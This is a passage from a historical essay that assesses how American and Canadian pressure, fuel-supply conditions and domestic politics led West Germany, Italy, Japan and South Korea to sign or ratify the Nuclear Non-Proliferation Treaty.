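Miller asks what a protector must offer for its assurance to work. Gerzhoy mentions troops and consultation on strategy, but also reports that Bonn became interested in nuclear weapons again after Johnson dropped the Multilateral Force, which implies that Bonn also wanted shared control. Later events suggest that it would settle for less. It signed with only a consultative role and a limited right to object, and after a 1967 agreement had let the United States withdraw 35,000 military personnel, though by then it probably knew that nothing better was on offer.

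Miller also asks why an ally would start a weapons programme if it could foresee that its protector would coerce it. Perhaps it hopes to keep the programme secret, or to trade it for more protection. Miller suggests that Bonn did not expect harsh treatment because Washington had no reputation for punishing such programmes until the 1970s. For the 1960s, the bargaining explanation fits better. West German politicians openly warned the Americans about what their successors might do, which would have made a programme harder to hide but was quite a good way to gain a say in decisions.

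### How much did American threats do?

Gerzhoy's main evidence is a conversation in February 1968 between Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, and Rainer Barzel, a leading Christian Democrat representing Kiesinger. Rostow said that if West Germany refused to sign and built its own weapons, it would "tear apart the Alliance" and "might well be destroyed". Lutsch quotes what appears to be another part of the same conversation, in which Rostow assured Barzel that the Soviet Union could not use the treaty to challenge NATO's consultation or its sharing of nuclear weapons. If so, Rostow gave a warning and an assurance in the same meeting, which is very close to what Gerzhoy's theory predicts.

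Lanoszka doubts that Rostow's warning had much effect. By 1968 the West Germans had already decided against an independent bomb, so Rostow was warning them against something they were not planning. Barzel evidently left the warning out of his memorandum summarising the conversation for Kiesinger, who never signed the treaty in any case. The historians Jonas Schneider and Makreeta Lahti find that the Johnson administration had chosen "patience, explanation and friendly persuasion" over harsher methods.

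The missing warning is the strongest of these points, although Barzel could have passed it on in person. It is also unclear whether Rostow was making a threat. Telling an ally that its policy would wreck the alliance may be a threat to leave or a forecast of how a dozen other governments and the Soviet Union would react. Either would discourage the ally, but only a threat would be coercion by the United States.

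Gerzhoy also points to 1967, when Chancellor Kiesinger went from denouncing the treaty to privately assuring the Americans that he would not obstruct it. Gerzhoy attributes the change to heavy American pressure, but Lanoszka thinks Kiesinger may have been bargaining all along. The change came while Bonn was negotiating for concessions, so it fits either explanation.

Lanoszka's rival theory is that an ally judges its protector mostly by the troops on the ground. If the protector seems likely to make a large withdrawal without the ally's agreement, the ally starts thinking about nuclear weapons, and threatening to leave can then only increase its fear. On this view, the United States finds it easier to prevent an ally's interest in the bomb than to remove it. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* records that, as the treaty neared approval at the United Nations,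 an American analyst similarly argued that the United States had to keep a presence around the world so that vulnerable countries would not feel pressed to make nuclear decisions.

The events of 1956 fit Lanoszka's theory well. The 1967 withdrawal does not count against the theory, since Bonn had helped to negotiate that withdrawal. But the theory is much better at explaining why an ally wants the bomb than why it signs a treaty renouncing it. Lanoszka expects economic and technological pressure to work best at getting an ally to sign, but finds that even this pressure achieved little in West Germany.

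American spending on troops in Germany was draining US gold reserves, and Washington wanted Bonn to return the money by buying American weapons. In October 1963 the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, privately told the West German defence minister that the troops would stay only if Bonn paid. The next day he publicly promised that all six divisions would remain as long as they were needed. Here too, the United States combined a threat with an assurance, but in the first year of the 1964 agreement West Germany paid 267 million dollars of the 1.14 billion it had promised. The threat was hard to believe because both governments knew that withdrawing the troops would hurt American interests in Europe nearly as much as German ones. A threat to withdraw them over the treaty would have been hard to believe for the same reason.

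Lutsch raises a more basic objection, that there was no West German bomb for American pressure to stop. He argues that Bonn wanted more influence over NATO's nuclear policy and never intended to build its own weapons, because trying would have been suicidal for a country so exposed to the Soviet Union and so dependent on the United States. The treaty put West Germany's existing non-nuclear status into law. This argument is convincing for the 1960s, the focus of most of Lutsch's archival work. It is harder to square with the 1957 project, which Adenauer entered when he thought the Americans might be leaving. Lutsch could reply that the project was itself a bid for influence, and it lasted only six months, which is probably too short to settle the question.

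If Lutsch is right about the later years, West Germany gave up less by complying than the speeches of 1967 implied. It stood to lose a bargaining position and a claim to equal rank with Britain and France, more than a weapon it was about to build.

### Nixon's order

President Nixon's directive of February 1969 against pressing other governments to join the treaty is especially hard for Gerzhoy to explain, because it singled out West Germany. Kissinger (1969) relayed it in *National Security Decision Memorandum 6*, instructing officials only to express optimism that others would join. West Germany signed less than ten months later.

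Nixon's order ruled out open pressure, but he was still interested in influence. On the same day, the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 13* (1969) called for a study of key countries' positions and how the United States could influence their decisions to sign or ratify. Nixon also could not undo the effect of warnings that Johnson's officials had already given, so a defender of Gerzhoy can argue that the threat had already worked by 1969.

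Even so, if American pressure had been holding a reluctant government to the treaty, Bonn should have delayed further once that pressure eased. Kiesinger did continue to delay, telling Nixon that the treaty was still difficult because it divided his country and his party. But the deadlock ended when the government changed, at a time when Washington was not pressing Bonn. According to one American document, the lack of pressure had calmed emotional resistance in Germany.

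West German leaders felt constrained by the alliance, regardless of what Nixon ordered. In mid-1968 Egon Bahr, Brandt's closest adviser, wrote that West Germany could not stand against both East and West, and that straining relations with its American protector was especially serious. Brandt feared that nobody would be prepared to defend West Germany if it refused to sign. Kiesinger had concluded as early as 1966 that West Germany could not reject such a treaty, and in 1969 he said that in the end one has to give way to a superpower. These private remarks are better evidence of pressure than anything Rostow told Barzel, although none of the three men referred to a particular American threat and they had worked out the consequences of refusing for themselves.

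### Ostpolitik and the change of government

Brandt also expected signing the treaty to help his Ostpolitik, or eastern policy, which aimed to improve relations with the Soviet Union and its allies. For years Bonn had shunned nearly every government that recognised East Germany. The Soviet bloc wanted West Germany to end that practice, accept the post-war border between East Germany and Poland, and join the treaty. Without these steps, Brandt's policy would not have been credible in Moscow. Soon after the election he pledged to sign, and shortly afterwards he opened talks with the Soviet Union and Poland.

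The clearest reward for signing therefore came from the Soviet Union rather than the United States, and Articles IV and VI had little to do with it. It was not a firm offer, as Soviet leaders were still sceptical of West German intentions in December 1969. Nixon and Kissinger were wary of Ostpolitik, so Brandt probably did not adopt it to please them. But he thought it required strong ties to NATO, and American assurances over the previous three years let him tell his critics that the treaty would leave those ties intact.

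Lanoszka concludes that the change of government and its new foreign policy led West Germany to sign. This explains the timing, but Kiesinger's remarks suggest that a Christian Democratic chancellor would eventually have signed too. Such a chancellor would first have had to win over Strauss or govern without him, would have wanted more concessions from Moscow, and might well have waited until the inspection agreement of 1973.

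## Italy and Japan: nuclear fuel and the price of ratification

Italy and Japan had nuclear industries that relied on foreign uranium, and both ratified the treaty only after India's nuclear test of 18 May 1974. O'Mahoney argues that the test explains the timing. In his account, it first made ratification less likely by helping the treaty's opponents in both countries. It then made ratification more likely because the United States and Canada became willing to press governments that had not yet ratified.

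### How India's test changed American and Canadian policy

Nixon's 1969 order against pressing other governments to join the treaty still stood when India exploded its nuclear device. Five days later Kissinger, by then secretary of state as well as national security adviser, acted on Nixon's behalf to commission a study of whether the United States should press more states to join. In June Joseph Sisco, a senior State Department official, told colleagues that he had not liked how the United States had "relaxed" over the treaty, and that it should take the treaty up again.

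Kissinger was sceptical, and at a staff meeting on 8 August he asked why the treaty mattered so much and whether the United States could do anything to make a state ratify. Winston Lord, his head of policy planning, answered that the treaty was the main worldwide instrument they had, affected what members could export, and banned "peaceful" explosions. Fred Iklé, the arms control director, added that ratification would make it harder at home for a government to decide later to build a bomb. They hoped that making nuclear deliveries depend on membership might persuade Italy and Japan to ratify.

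Canada had a more direct reason to act, since India had made the plutonium for its device in a Canadian research reactor. The Canadian government reviewed its export policy and in December 1974 announced to the House of Commons that it would require much stricter safeguards. It would make no nuclear deals with a state that had not ratified the treaty. Canadian officials had been considering such a policy since June, when A. E. Ritchie, the under-secretary for external affairs, told Kissinger that the question was also about protecting the treaty: "Not India, but the others." Canada applied the new condition to Italy and also to South Korea, which wanted to buy a Canadian reactor.

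Canada stated its condition openly, while the Americans mostly hinted. O'Mahoney attributes this to the United States having far more alliance business with these governments than Canada did, so a quarrel over fuel could put more of its other aims at risk.

American officials later claimed more credit for European ratifications than they deserved. West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg all ratified on 2 May 1975, and a White House official counted most of them as successes for American encouragement. But the West German and Dutch parliaments had approved the treaty before India's nuclear test, and in planning papers American officials treated both countries as partners in approaching Italy, the only one of the five that was a target. The shared date is therefore weaker evidence of coercion than it first appears.

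### Italy's attempt to keep the fuel without the treaty

Italy had a lot to give up. By 1974 it had a pilot plant for reprocessing spent fuel, a research programme on centrifuges (fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium) and a share in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment consortium. It was also developing a missile that could reportedly carry a one-ton warhead 1,600 kilometres.

None of this proves that Italy wanted a bomb. According to Nuti's *Italy as a Hedging State?*, a chapter of Bini and Londero's *Nuclear Italy* (2017), the available sources suggest that the government never considered a nuclear test, although the records of the military's own nuclear centre could change this picture. Nuti thinks Italy was hedging by strengthening its technology and delaying ratification so that later governments would have as many options as possible.

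Until April 1973 Italy, like West Germany, could say that it was waiting for Euratom and the IAEA to agree on inspections before ratifying the treaty. Once they agreed, the Italian government needed another reason to delay. In February 1974 an inter-ministerial meeting decided to send the inspection agreement to parliament and deal with the treaty separately.

Italy received American fuel under an agreement between the United States and Euratom. In early May, Roberto Ducci, the foreign ministry's director of political affairs, argued to an American diplomat that approving the inspection agreement would keep these deliveries safe. Italy could then, he said, wait for the results of the 1975 review conference before deciding whether to ratify the treaty.

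Ducci said this before India's test, so the policy of delay predates the test. But German, British and American diplomats noticed Italian interest in the treaty declining after the test, which also brought opposition to the treaty into the open. In June Roberto Gaja, the ministry's most senior official, wrote under a pen name that the treaty had failed and that Italy should seek to change it. He proposed a third class of "non-military nuclear states", which would have the technology to build a bomb quickly but choose not to.

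In September *Politica e strategia*, a magazine with links to the extreme right, published its director's call for Italian tactical nuclear weapons. The same issue carried an article by Achille Albonetti, who had negotiated abroad for Italy's nuclear agency. He listed the steps Italy would have to take to build a bomb but said he preferred a joint European force.

The articles caused an uproar that lasted for weeks. The press grouped Gaja and Albonetti with right-wing conspirators, members of parliament demanded an inquiry into Albonetti, and 142 physicists wrote to the foreign ministry asking for immediate ratification. O'Mahoney cites the uproar as evidence that the test disrupted ratification, but in Nuti's account it helped to weaken the treaty's opponents. Nuti's reading seems better. By December 1974, opposing the treaty was politically damaging in Italy, and foreign governments were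 only partly responsible for that.

### American hints and a Canadian refusal

The oil embargo of October 1973 had made nuclear power look urgent. The Italian government was considering building twenty nuclear plants by 1985, and it would need uranium, enrichment and money from abroad to do so.

American officials tried to make the Italians less certain of getting nuclear fuel. The embassy in Rome warned against doing anything that would reassure Italy about its supplies while it stayed outside the treaty. In late 1974 Arnaldo Angelini, president of the state electricity company Enel, asked President Ford and other Americans to help finance an expansion that included four nuclear plants, using credits from the Export-Import Bank, a U.S. government agency that finances American exports. The State Department suggested that Kissinger tell the Italians that prompt ratification would help remove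 legal and political obstacles to such cooperation.

Iklé was blunter in January 1975, when he told an Italian diplomat, Eric Da Rin, that if Italy did not ratify, Congress would assert itself and relations over nuclear cooperation and credits might deteriorate. Da Rin complained that everyone was putting pressure on Italy even though neither superpower had protested India's nuclear test. Iklé replied that India would have trouble getting credits from Congress too.

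Other governments also pressed Italy. West German officials feared that an Italian refusal would reopen the controversy over the treaty in their own country, and their foreign minister raised the issue in Rome at the end of February. A Soviet diplomat said that his government was talking to the Italians about it "all the time". But the Americans and West Germans disliked pressing an ally, and each often asked the other to take the lead.

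Italy responded by asking for a waiver of the clause that kept the inspection agreement between Euratom and the IAEA in force only while the states concerned were parties to the NPT. The waiver would have let Italy get the inspections its suppliers required, and therefore the fuel, without ratifying the treaty. The Americans and Europeans recognised this and told Italy that the inspection agreement would not take effect until every state concerned, including Italy, had joined the treaty.

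Meanwhile Aldo Moro, who had become prime minister in November 1974, looked for uranium elsewhere. Gough Whitlam, the Australian prime minister, visited Rome in late January. He did not mention ratification as a condition, but he promised nothing because his government had not yet settled its uranium export policy. Pierre Trudeau, the Canadian prime minister, came in March. Moro and his foreign minister, Mariano Rumor, made clear that they badly wanted a supply agreement. The Canadians promised only to consider the request seriously once Italy had ratified both the treaty and the inspection agreement. Trudeau explained that Canada's experience with India had made it sensitive about safeguards.

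The Italian cabinet agreed to send the treaty to parliament on 19 February, some weeks before Trudeau arrived, so his refusal does not fully explain why Italy ratified. Ministers may already have been reacting to Canada's new policy, announced in December, and to the poor reception of their request for a waiver.

Nuti suggests that the meetings with Whitlam and Trudeau removed the government's last doubts. As late as 7 February, Ducci had told Iklé that ratification might take another year, and the American embassy still worried that Italy would attach reservations. After Trudeau's visit, the government submitted the treaty on 26 March, parliament completed its approval on 23 April, and Italy ratified on 2 May. Trudeau may well have contributed to this speed, but the review conference may have too, since it opened on 5 May and only parties could fully take part.

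A CIA note of 25 April gave much the same reasons. The CIA judged that Italy had probably decided to ratify when it found too little support in the IAEA for the waiver. The note also mentioned Canada's condition, the planned power plants and the review conference.

### Moro's explanation

In April 1975 Carlo Perrone Capano, the Italian ambassador in Tokyo, begged Moro not to put his name to such an unequal treaty. Moro answered on 7 May, five days after Italy had ratified. The last reason he gave was Italy's need to buy uranium, which he said another oil crisis might make more pressing. He wrote that the Western suppliers had "unmistakably conditioned their deliveries to our ratification", and that Italy could develop advanced technology and avoid being left behind only if it ratified.

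Moro's letter is about as direct as such evidence gets, because in it a head of government tells one of his own diplomats that suppliers had set a condition and that he had met it. But Moro was defending himself to a critic, and foreign pressure is a convenient excuse. Fuel was also only one of several reasons, so we can't conclude from the letter that it was decisive.

Other remarks make Italy's concern about fuel harder to dismiss as an excuse. In April, Rumor had told the Americans that Italy's action on the treaty was directly linked to its concern about long-term fuel supplies. In July, Gaja, by then ambassador in Washington, used his first meeting there to make sure that supplies of enriched uranium would not be cut off. Gaja had opposed the treaty and had no reason to make excuses for Moro, so he was probably worried about the fuel himself.

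Other governments also promised Italy a "quasi-permanent" seat on the IAEA's Board of Governors in return for ratifying. Ducci said this "more or less compensated" Italy for accepting the role of a non-nuclear power. The seat was a clear inducement, and it addressed the loss of rank that Italian diplomats most disliked about the treaty. But none of the evidence suggests that Italy would have ratified for a board seat if its fuel supply had been secure.

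Italy would probably have joined eventually even without the pressure over fuel, because its European partners were ready and its press and scientists had turned against delay. Because of the pressure, Italy joined sooner and could not do what Ducci wanted, which was to keep the fuel and postpone the treaty indefinitely.

### What Japan asked for

Japan signed the treaty on 3 February 1970 and warned that ratification would take time. It wanted progress on nuclear disarmament, security guarantees for states without nuclear weapons, and equal treatment in civilian nuclear energy. The United States was about to return Okinawa, where it kept nuclear weapons, and the historian Ayako Kusunoki conjectures that Prime Minister Eisaku Sato accepted the treaty partly in the hope of getting the island back without them.

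| What Japan wanted | What it had by June 1976 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards no worse than Euratom's | An agreement with the IAEA, reached in early 1975, that let Japan partly inspect itself |
| Access to civilian nuclear technology | American statements that cooperation would be easier with a member, but no new guarantee |
| Reaffirmed American protection | A restatement in April 1975 that the United States would defend Japan against nuclear or conventional attack |
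| Nuclear disarmament | No new commitment by the nuclear powers |

The inspection terms were the only real improvement on what the treaty offered. They mattered to Japanese companies, which did not want to face stricter controls than their European competitors. The United States made its statement on defence when the foreign minister, Kiichi Miyazawa, visited Washington. Like most of the assurances West Germany had obtained, it repeated an existing commitment.

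In January 1972 Japan's ambassador in Washington said that inspection was the only thing holding up ratification. That issue was settled in early 1975, but Japan took more than another year to ratify, so there were evidently other obstacles, including one from the United States.

### Nixon's advice to take time

On 7 January 1972, about six weeks before Nixon's visit to China, Sato met him at the president's house in San Clemente, California. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum for the President's File*, Sato asked whether Japan should move rapidly to ratify the treaty. Nixon answered that each country should decide for itself and that the United States was not putting pressure on Japan. This was his 1969 policy, but he then went beyond it, saying that Japan "might take its time, and thus keep any potential enemy concerned". He asked Sato to forget the remark.

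Nixon soon returned to the subject and told Sato that Japan's position would be stronger if potential opponents had some cause to worry, and that it was better not to say specifically what Japan would not do. He recalled that Eisenhower had thought it especially dangerous to tell an enemy what one would not do. Sato said that all Japanese abhorred nuclear weapons and described his visit to the museum in Hiroshima. Nixon replied with a hunting story whose point was that a sitting duck could easily become a Peking duck.

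O'Mahoney thinks this can only mean that Nixon wanted China to believe Japan might build a bomb. The hints about neighbours and the joke about Peking strongly support that reading. That doesn't mean Nixon wanted Japan to have one. According to Lanoszka, he later assured the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, that the United States opposed a nuclear-armed Japan. The two positions are compatible, since an American promise to restrain Japan would matter more to a Chinese leader who thought Japan needed restraining.

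Other American officials were still arguing for the treaty. Before Kissinger visited Tokyo in June 1972, the State Department wrote to him that the United States was preparing to put its own non-military nuclear plants under international safeguards, which should reassure Japanese industry. The department also wanted him to support the treaty publicly. Kissinger told Nixon afterwards that he had "mumbled around" when the ambassador was present. In private he had told Sato and Takeo Fukuda, another senior politician, that what Nixon said in San Clemente was still American policy. He repeated this to Sato in February 1973 and advised him to ignore what anyone else might say.

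The message reached other Japanese politicians. In March 1974, two months before India's test, the diplomat Toshio Yamazaki said that ministers who opposed the treaty were claiming that the United States was no longer enthusiastic about it. That September, Masahiro Nishibori, Japan's disarmament ambassador, told American officials about reports of Nixon's advice to Sato. He said that opponents within the governing party now relied largely on the claim that the Americans did not want Japan to ratify.

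Nishibori thought it might be enough for President Ford, when he visited Tokyo in November, to tell Prime Minister Kakuei Tanaka that he hoped Japan would ratify. This is hard to describe as coercion, because a Japanese official who wanted the treaty was asking for a foreign statement he could use against opponents at home.

Kissinger advised Ford not to press Japan heavily, but in his briefing notes he had Ford welcome Japan's stated intention to ratify. The confusion continued, and in February 1975 the American embassy reported a growing feeling in Tokyo that the United States no longer cared whether Japan ratified. State Department officials complained to Kissinger that Yasuhiro Nakasone, a leading conservative, was misrepresenting Kissinger's past comments as a sign of American indifference. Nakasone's version was not far from the truth, given what Kissinger had twice told Sato.

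On 24 February Robert Ingersoll, the deputy secretary of state, formally told Japan's ambassador that Kissinger wanted Japan to ratify as soon as possible. Ford and Kissinger gave further assurances, and Takeo Miki, who had replaced Tanaka as prime minister, promised Ford that he would go ahead with ratification.

O'Mahoney attributes Kissinger's reversal to India's test. Nixon's resignation in August 1974 is another possible cause, because the old advice had been Nixon's own. The American policy review began before Nixon resigned, which supports O'Mahoney's explanation, but Kissinger corrected the message to Tokyo only afterward. The test probably gave Kissinger a reason to change course, and the resignation made it easier.

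### Fuel and factions in Tokyo

India's test also directly affected Japanese politics. Yoshiro Kawashima, director of Japan's Nuclear Materials Control Center, said that two months earlier no politician or official would have openly argued for keeping the nuclear option. Such arguments were now common on the right of the governing Liberal Democratic Party. In June Tanaka said publicly that ratification was under serious reconsideration.

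American suppliers provided about 90 per cent of Japan's imported uranium and enrichment services, so any hint that fuel depended on ratification should have been persuasive. But the United States weakened its best argument in June 1974 by announcing plans to sell reactors and fuel to Egypt and Israel, neither of which had ratified the treaty. Kinji Moriyama, head of Japan's Science and Technology Agency, and other opponents of ratification immediately concluded that Japan could also get fuel without ratifying.

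After Congress objected to the sales, the administration demanded inspection of every nuclear plant in both countries, and by December the deals were in doubt. By July 1975 the embassy in Tokyo thought that stricter conditions like these had largely removed Japanese doubts.

After that, American hints about fuel were more believable. In September 1975 Kissinger told the Japanese government that ratification would simplify American exports of some nuclear materials and equipment. In November the main nuclear exporters met in London to coordinate their rules, and Japanese companies became convinced that future supplies would depend on the treaty. In early 1976 Iklé told visiting members of the Diet, Japan's parliament, that Congress would find it much easier to support dealings with treaty members. A Japanese government representative warned a Diet committee that staying outside the treaty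 would harm the country's nuclear power industry.

Lanoszka, by contrast, argues that Japan ratified mostly for domestic political reasons and that American coercion was conspicuously absent. The American and Japanese economies had become so interdependent that trade sanctions would have hurt the United States as well, and American officials feared a backlash in Japan. The United States had technological leverage over Japan's nuclear programme but, on his reading, did not use it.

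In this account, Miki's own party, the Liberal Democrats, delayed ratification. He announced in December 1974 that he would bring the treaty to the Diet, and the opposition Socialists and the centrist party Komeito supported it. But the Liberal Democrats' vice-president, the chairman of their executive board, and their research councils on foreign affairs and security were among the treaty's critics. The party was divided into factions, and Miki had trouble getting other major bills through the Diet too.

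The critics had a serious argument, because the treaty would bind Japan for decades while the United States could end the alliance at a year's notice. Minoru Genda, a far-right member of the upper house, said ratification would leave Japan at the mercy of American guarantees. Miki replied that keeping the nuclear option open contradicted Japan's declared policy of not making or possessing nuclear weapons or allowing them into the country. He won over the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the nuclear industry and then more of his party. Sato, whom Nixon had once advised to wait, said it was time to ratify. Miyazawa's trip to Washington helped, but the most hawkish members still wanted a new arrangement for bringing American nuclear weapons into Japan. Debate continued for about another year, until Japan ratified on 8 June 1976.

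These two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Lanoszka looks for an American threat and finds none, while O'Mahoney studies Japanese beliefs about their fuel supply and shows that American officials encouraged Japan's worries about it. The nuclear industry was an important part of Miki's coalition, and O'Mahoney's documents show why industry leaders wanted the treaty.

Japanese supporters of ratification raised that worry themselves. In August 1974, while Kissinger and his staff were still discussing whether to press Japan at all, Alexis Johnson, a former ambassador to Tokyo, told colleagues that these supporters were already arguing that Japan might eventually lose its American fuel if it refused to ratify. Miki also took up the treaty two months before Ingersoll's formal request. American pressure therefore does not explain well why he started, though it may help explain why he succeeded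 against so much resistance in his own party. Nishibori thought that if Japan did not ratify then, it never would.

The evidence for coercion is clearly stronger for Italy than for Japan. In Japan, American officials probably helped ratification most by withdrawing the advice that Nixon and Kissinger had given.

### Withheld benefit or threat?

American fuel for Italy's existing reactors is the easiest case to classify. In May 1974 Ducci expected deliveries to continue under the agreement with Euratom, so American officials were making a threat when they suggested that deliveries might stop, even when they only predicted what Congress might do. Japan had even more at stake because it had built its nuclear industry around American supplies. The messages it received usually described a benefit for treaty members, but Japanese companies understood that non-members might be denied it.

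The Export-Import Bank credits were closer to an offer, since Angelini was asking for new money to build new plants.

Canada's condition was stricter than anything the Americans said, but not obviously more coercive. O'Mahoney says Canada made continued supply depend on ratification. Yet the Italians were asking Trudeau for a new agreement, and the CIA called Canada a potential source of uranium, so to that extent Trudeau was withholding a benefit. But before December 1974 Italian planners could reasonably have expected to buy Canadian uranium without joining the treaty, and they had few alternatives during an oil crisis. Canada's action was probably coercive in its effect, though milder than cutting off fuel to a reactor already in use.

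Canada's role does not fit well with theories in which the nuclear powers enforce the treaty to protect their monopoly, because Canada had no nuclear weapons. It was angry about India and did not want its exports to contribute to another bomb. Canada had already joined the treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, so it was asking Italy to accept the same inferior status it had accepted itself. But as an American ally that benefited from American protection, it had its own interest in keeping the existing nuclear order.

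The Canadian case also shows that a supplier doesn't have to be a great power to press other states, provided that they cannot easily buy elsewhere. In 1967 Italy asked the United States for enriched uranium to power a naval supply ship. The Americans resisted, and an Italian diplomat warned that this might drive Italy to secure its own supply. By August 1969 Italy had found better terms, apparently in France, whose atomic energy commission eventually agreed to supply the fuel. Italy had no easy alternative in 1975, because Eurodif's plant was not yet producing, Whitlam had nothing to sell, and the Americans and Europeans had rejected the waiver. If Whitlam had brought a uranium contract to Rome, Moro could have refused Trudeau's condition much more easily.

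## South Korea and Taiwan: treaty members with weapons programmes

South Korea ratified the treaty nine days before Italy, after Canada had set it much the same condition. South Korea had a bomb programme, whereas no one has shown that Italy did. Its president, Park Chung Hee, kept the programme going for twenty months after ratification. Taiwan joined in 1970, but its scientists worked on and off until 1988 on what looked like preparation for a bomb. The United States put far more pressure on both governments after they joined than before.

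### Park's programme after the troop cuts

In early 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw an infantry division from South Korea, about 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops there. Park objected strongly. He already thought Washington had responded weakly to crises with North Korea in 1968 and 1969. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, Nixon's dealings with China also made him wonder whether the Americans would start talking to North Korea without his knowledge. The events that followed fit Lanoszka's theory about unilateral troop withdrawals.

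Park called his secret programme the 890 Project. Its starting date is uncertain. *Bringing Seoul into the Nonproliferation Regime* (Jang 2017) dates the government's decision to make a plutonium bomb to 1972. O'Mahoney cites a two-billion-dollar plan from late 1973, and a 1978 CIA report says Park authorised the programme in late 1974. Park's papers might settle the question, but nobody seems to know what happened to them after his assassination in 1979.

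To get plutonium, South Korea was negotiating with France for a reprocessing plant and with Canada for two heavy-water reactors, a CANDU power reactor and a smaller NRX research reactor. The CANDU runs on natural uranium, and operators can refuel it while it is running, which makes the plutonium harder for inspectors to track. The NRX was the type of reactor that had made the plutonium for India's test.

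Jang thinks South Korea needed these reactors for its weapons programme. In 1973, however, Korean officials told the Canadians that they wanted them because many countries sold natural uranium, whereas the power plant South Korea was already building could use only American enriched uranium. South Korea probably had both motives, but the energy motive is better documented.

American officials learned only gradually what Park was doing. In July 1974 the embassy in Seoul reported a "visceral feeling" that senior defence planners wanted to be able to build nuclear weapons eventually. A South Korean foreign ministry official had told the embassy that the country's intelligence agency and defence ministry opposed ratifying the treaty. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) reproduces the embassy's telegram. It also describes a secret report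 prepared for Kissinger that November, according to which Park had told Korean journalists that he had ordered his scientists to build bombs by 1977.

### Canada's condition, date by date

By early May 1974, South Korea and Canada had almost finished the agreement required before any reactor sale, and only the signatures seemed to be missing. After India's nuclear test, Canada reopened the negotiations. In June it demanded control over any plutonium made in its reactors, and hinted that it might withhold a loan of some 570 million Canadian dollars for the project if South Korea refused. The Korean atomic research institute objected, but the cabinet approved the stricter text in July.

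South Korea's foreign minister, Kim Dong Jo, first proposed trading ratification for the reactor. On 15 November he told his Canadian counterpart, Allan MacEachen, that he "might" ask his government to ratify if Canada made this a condition of selling a CANDU. On 12 December Canadian ministers worried that the Americans would get the sale if Canada pressed South Korea too hard, but a week later they adopted the condition.

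| 1975 | Canada and South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 6 January | MacEachen writes to Kim about the reactor and the treaty | – |
| 20 January | Canada's ambassador says it will reconsider the sale if South Korea refuses to ratify | – |
| 23 January | Korean ministers and officials recommend ratification | – |
| 24 January | – | The State Department tells Canada that it has set South Korea no such condition |
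| 26 February | A Canadian diplomat passes on word that Park has decided to ratify | The American ambassador urges South Korea again to ratify |
| 4 March | – | Kissinger instructs the embassy to press for ratification |
| 7 March | Park approves sending the treaty to the National Assembly | A senator introduces a resolution to delay a reactor loan |
| 19 March | The National Assembly approves the treaty | – |
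| 23 April | South Korea deposits its ratification in Washington | – |

O'Mahoney, following the historian Lyong Choi, says the letter of 6 January already made the sale conditional on ratification. Jang, who read the Korean foreign ministry's file, says the letter announced Canada's decision to supply a CANDU and asked again about the treaty. In Jang's account, Ambassador John Stiles made the explicit threat two weeks later. Stiles added that Canada would be "willing to discuss" the research reactor once South Korea had ratified, though this was probably an empty promise, given Canada's new export policy.

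Three days after Stiles's visit, the Korean ministers and officials agreed on three recommendations. South Korea should ask for both reactors. If Canada would not sell both, the government should suspend the purchase and invite bids for other reactor types. The government should also take the steps needed to ratify the treaty, whether or not the heavy-water project went ahead.

Jang gives little weight to the third recommendation, but it complicates the claim that South Korea joined to get the reactors. Taken literally, it means the officials were willing to ratify without them. Canada's demand forced a decision, but the officials seem to have cared about more than the reactors. The foreign ministry had argued that dropping the deal could damage cooperation with Canada and make other countries more suspicious of South Korea's nuclear plans.

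Sources differ on when Park decided to ratify. On 26 February Gordon Longmuir, a Canadian diplomat in Seoul, told the American embassy that Park had decided to do so, citing a Korean official who had confided in him that morning. Jang dates Park's formal approval to 7 March, after the prime minister had endorsed the recommendations. Park may have made up his mind before signing anything, or Longmuir's source may have treated the prime minister's approval as final. The National Assembly's vote was a formality, since Park appointed a third of its members and his party held many of the other seats.

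### Canada or the United States?

The political scientists Daniel Drezner and Nicholas Miller both credit American pressure for South Korea's ratification of the treaty. In their account, Congress threatened to block an Export-Import Bank loan for Kori-2, South Korea's second American reactor, and South Korea ratified soon afterwards. This view is still common. The Korea Economic Institute (2026), for example, attributes South Korea's entry into the treaty to American leverage over technical cooperation.

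The chronology is a serious problem for this account. Senator Adlai Stevenson III introduced the resolution on 7 March, but Congress did not pass it. A similar one reached the House three days later. Stevenson's resolution asked for a delay while Congress reviewed the rules on nuclear exports, and Kori-2 received attention partly because it was the first such loan to come up under a new procedure. 7 March ended in Seoul before noon that day in Washington, so Park had probably approved ratification, and his prime minister certainly had, before Stevenson introduced the resolution.

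Canada does not seem to have been acting for the United States either. In early January the American embassy in Ottawa knew that Canada was urging South Korea to ratify, but did not think the reactor sale depended on ratification. When Canadian diplomats asked later that month whether Washington was pressing South Korea too, the State Department said it had made none of its dealings conditional on the treaty.

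Some of the testimony for Canada's influence comes from Canadians, who had reason to exaggerate it. Longmuir and his embassy thought Park had decided "largely because of Canadian pressure". In December 1975 MacEachen told a parliamentary committee that South Korea had ratified "certainly at our suggestion or at our urging", when it helped him to show that the reactor sale had achieved something. The Korean ministry's records of the January meetings are better evidence, because their authors were not trying to impress anyone in Ottawa. The American ambassador to the IAEA also reported that month that the South Korean mission was suddenly asking about the treaty, which it had previously met with "little more than blank stare".

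So O'Mahoney and Jang are right that Canada caused the decision, though the United States may have affected it in smaller ways. Choi argues that the Korean government took MacEachen's letter as a sign of American concern. If so, that perceived concern added to the pressure of Canada's demand, whether or not the United States was behind it.

American pressure may also have sped up ratification. In late February Longmuir expected the cabinet to approve the treaty in April. Kissinger then told the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, to press for ratification, and by 7 March Park was sending the treaty to a special session of the National Assembly that opened four days later. Jang found no record of Sneider seeing Park in the intervening days, and the treaty's review conference in May was another reason to hurry, but it is quite plausible that American pressure brought ratification forward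 by a few weeks.

Canada's condition was more clearly a threat to South Korea than to Italy, because Italy was asking for a new uranium contract, while South Korea had nearly concluded its agreement before Canada changed the terms. Even Canadian ministers thought in December that the sale was "too late to reverse". But Kim had offered to consider ratification before anyone threatened him, which suggests that he did not see it as a large concession, and Park was not yet keeping the promise he gave in exchange for the reactor.

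### The French reprocessing plant

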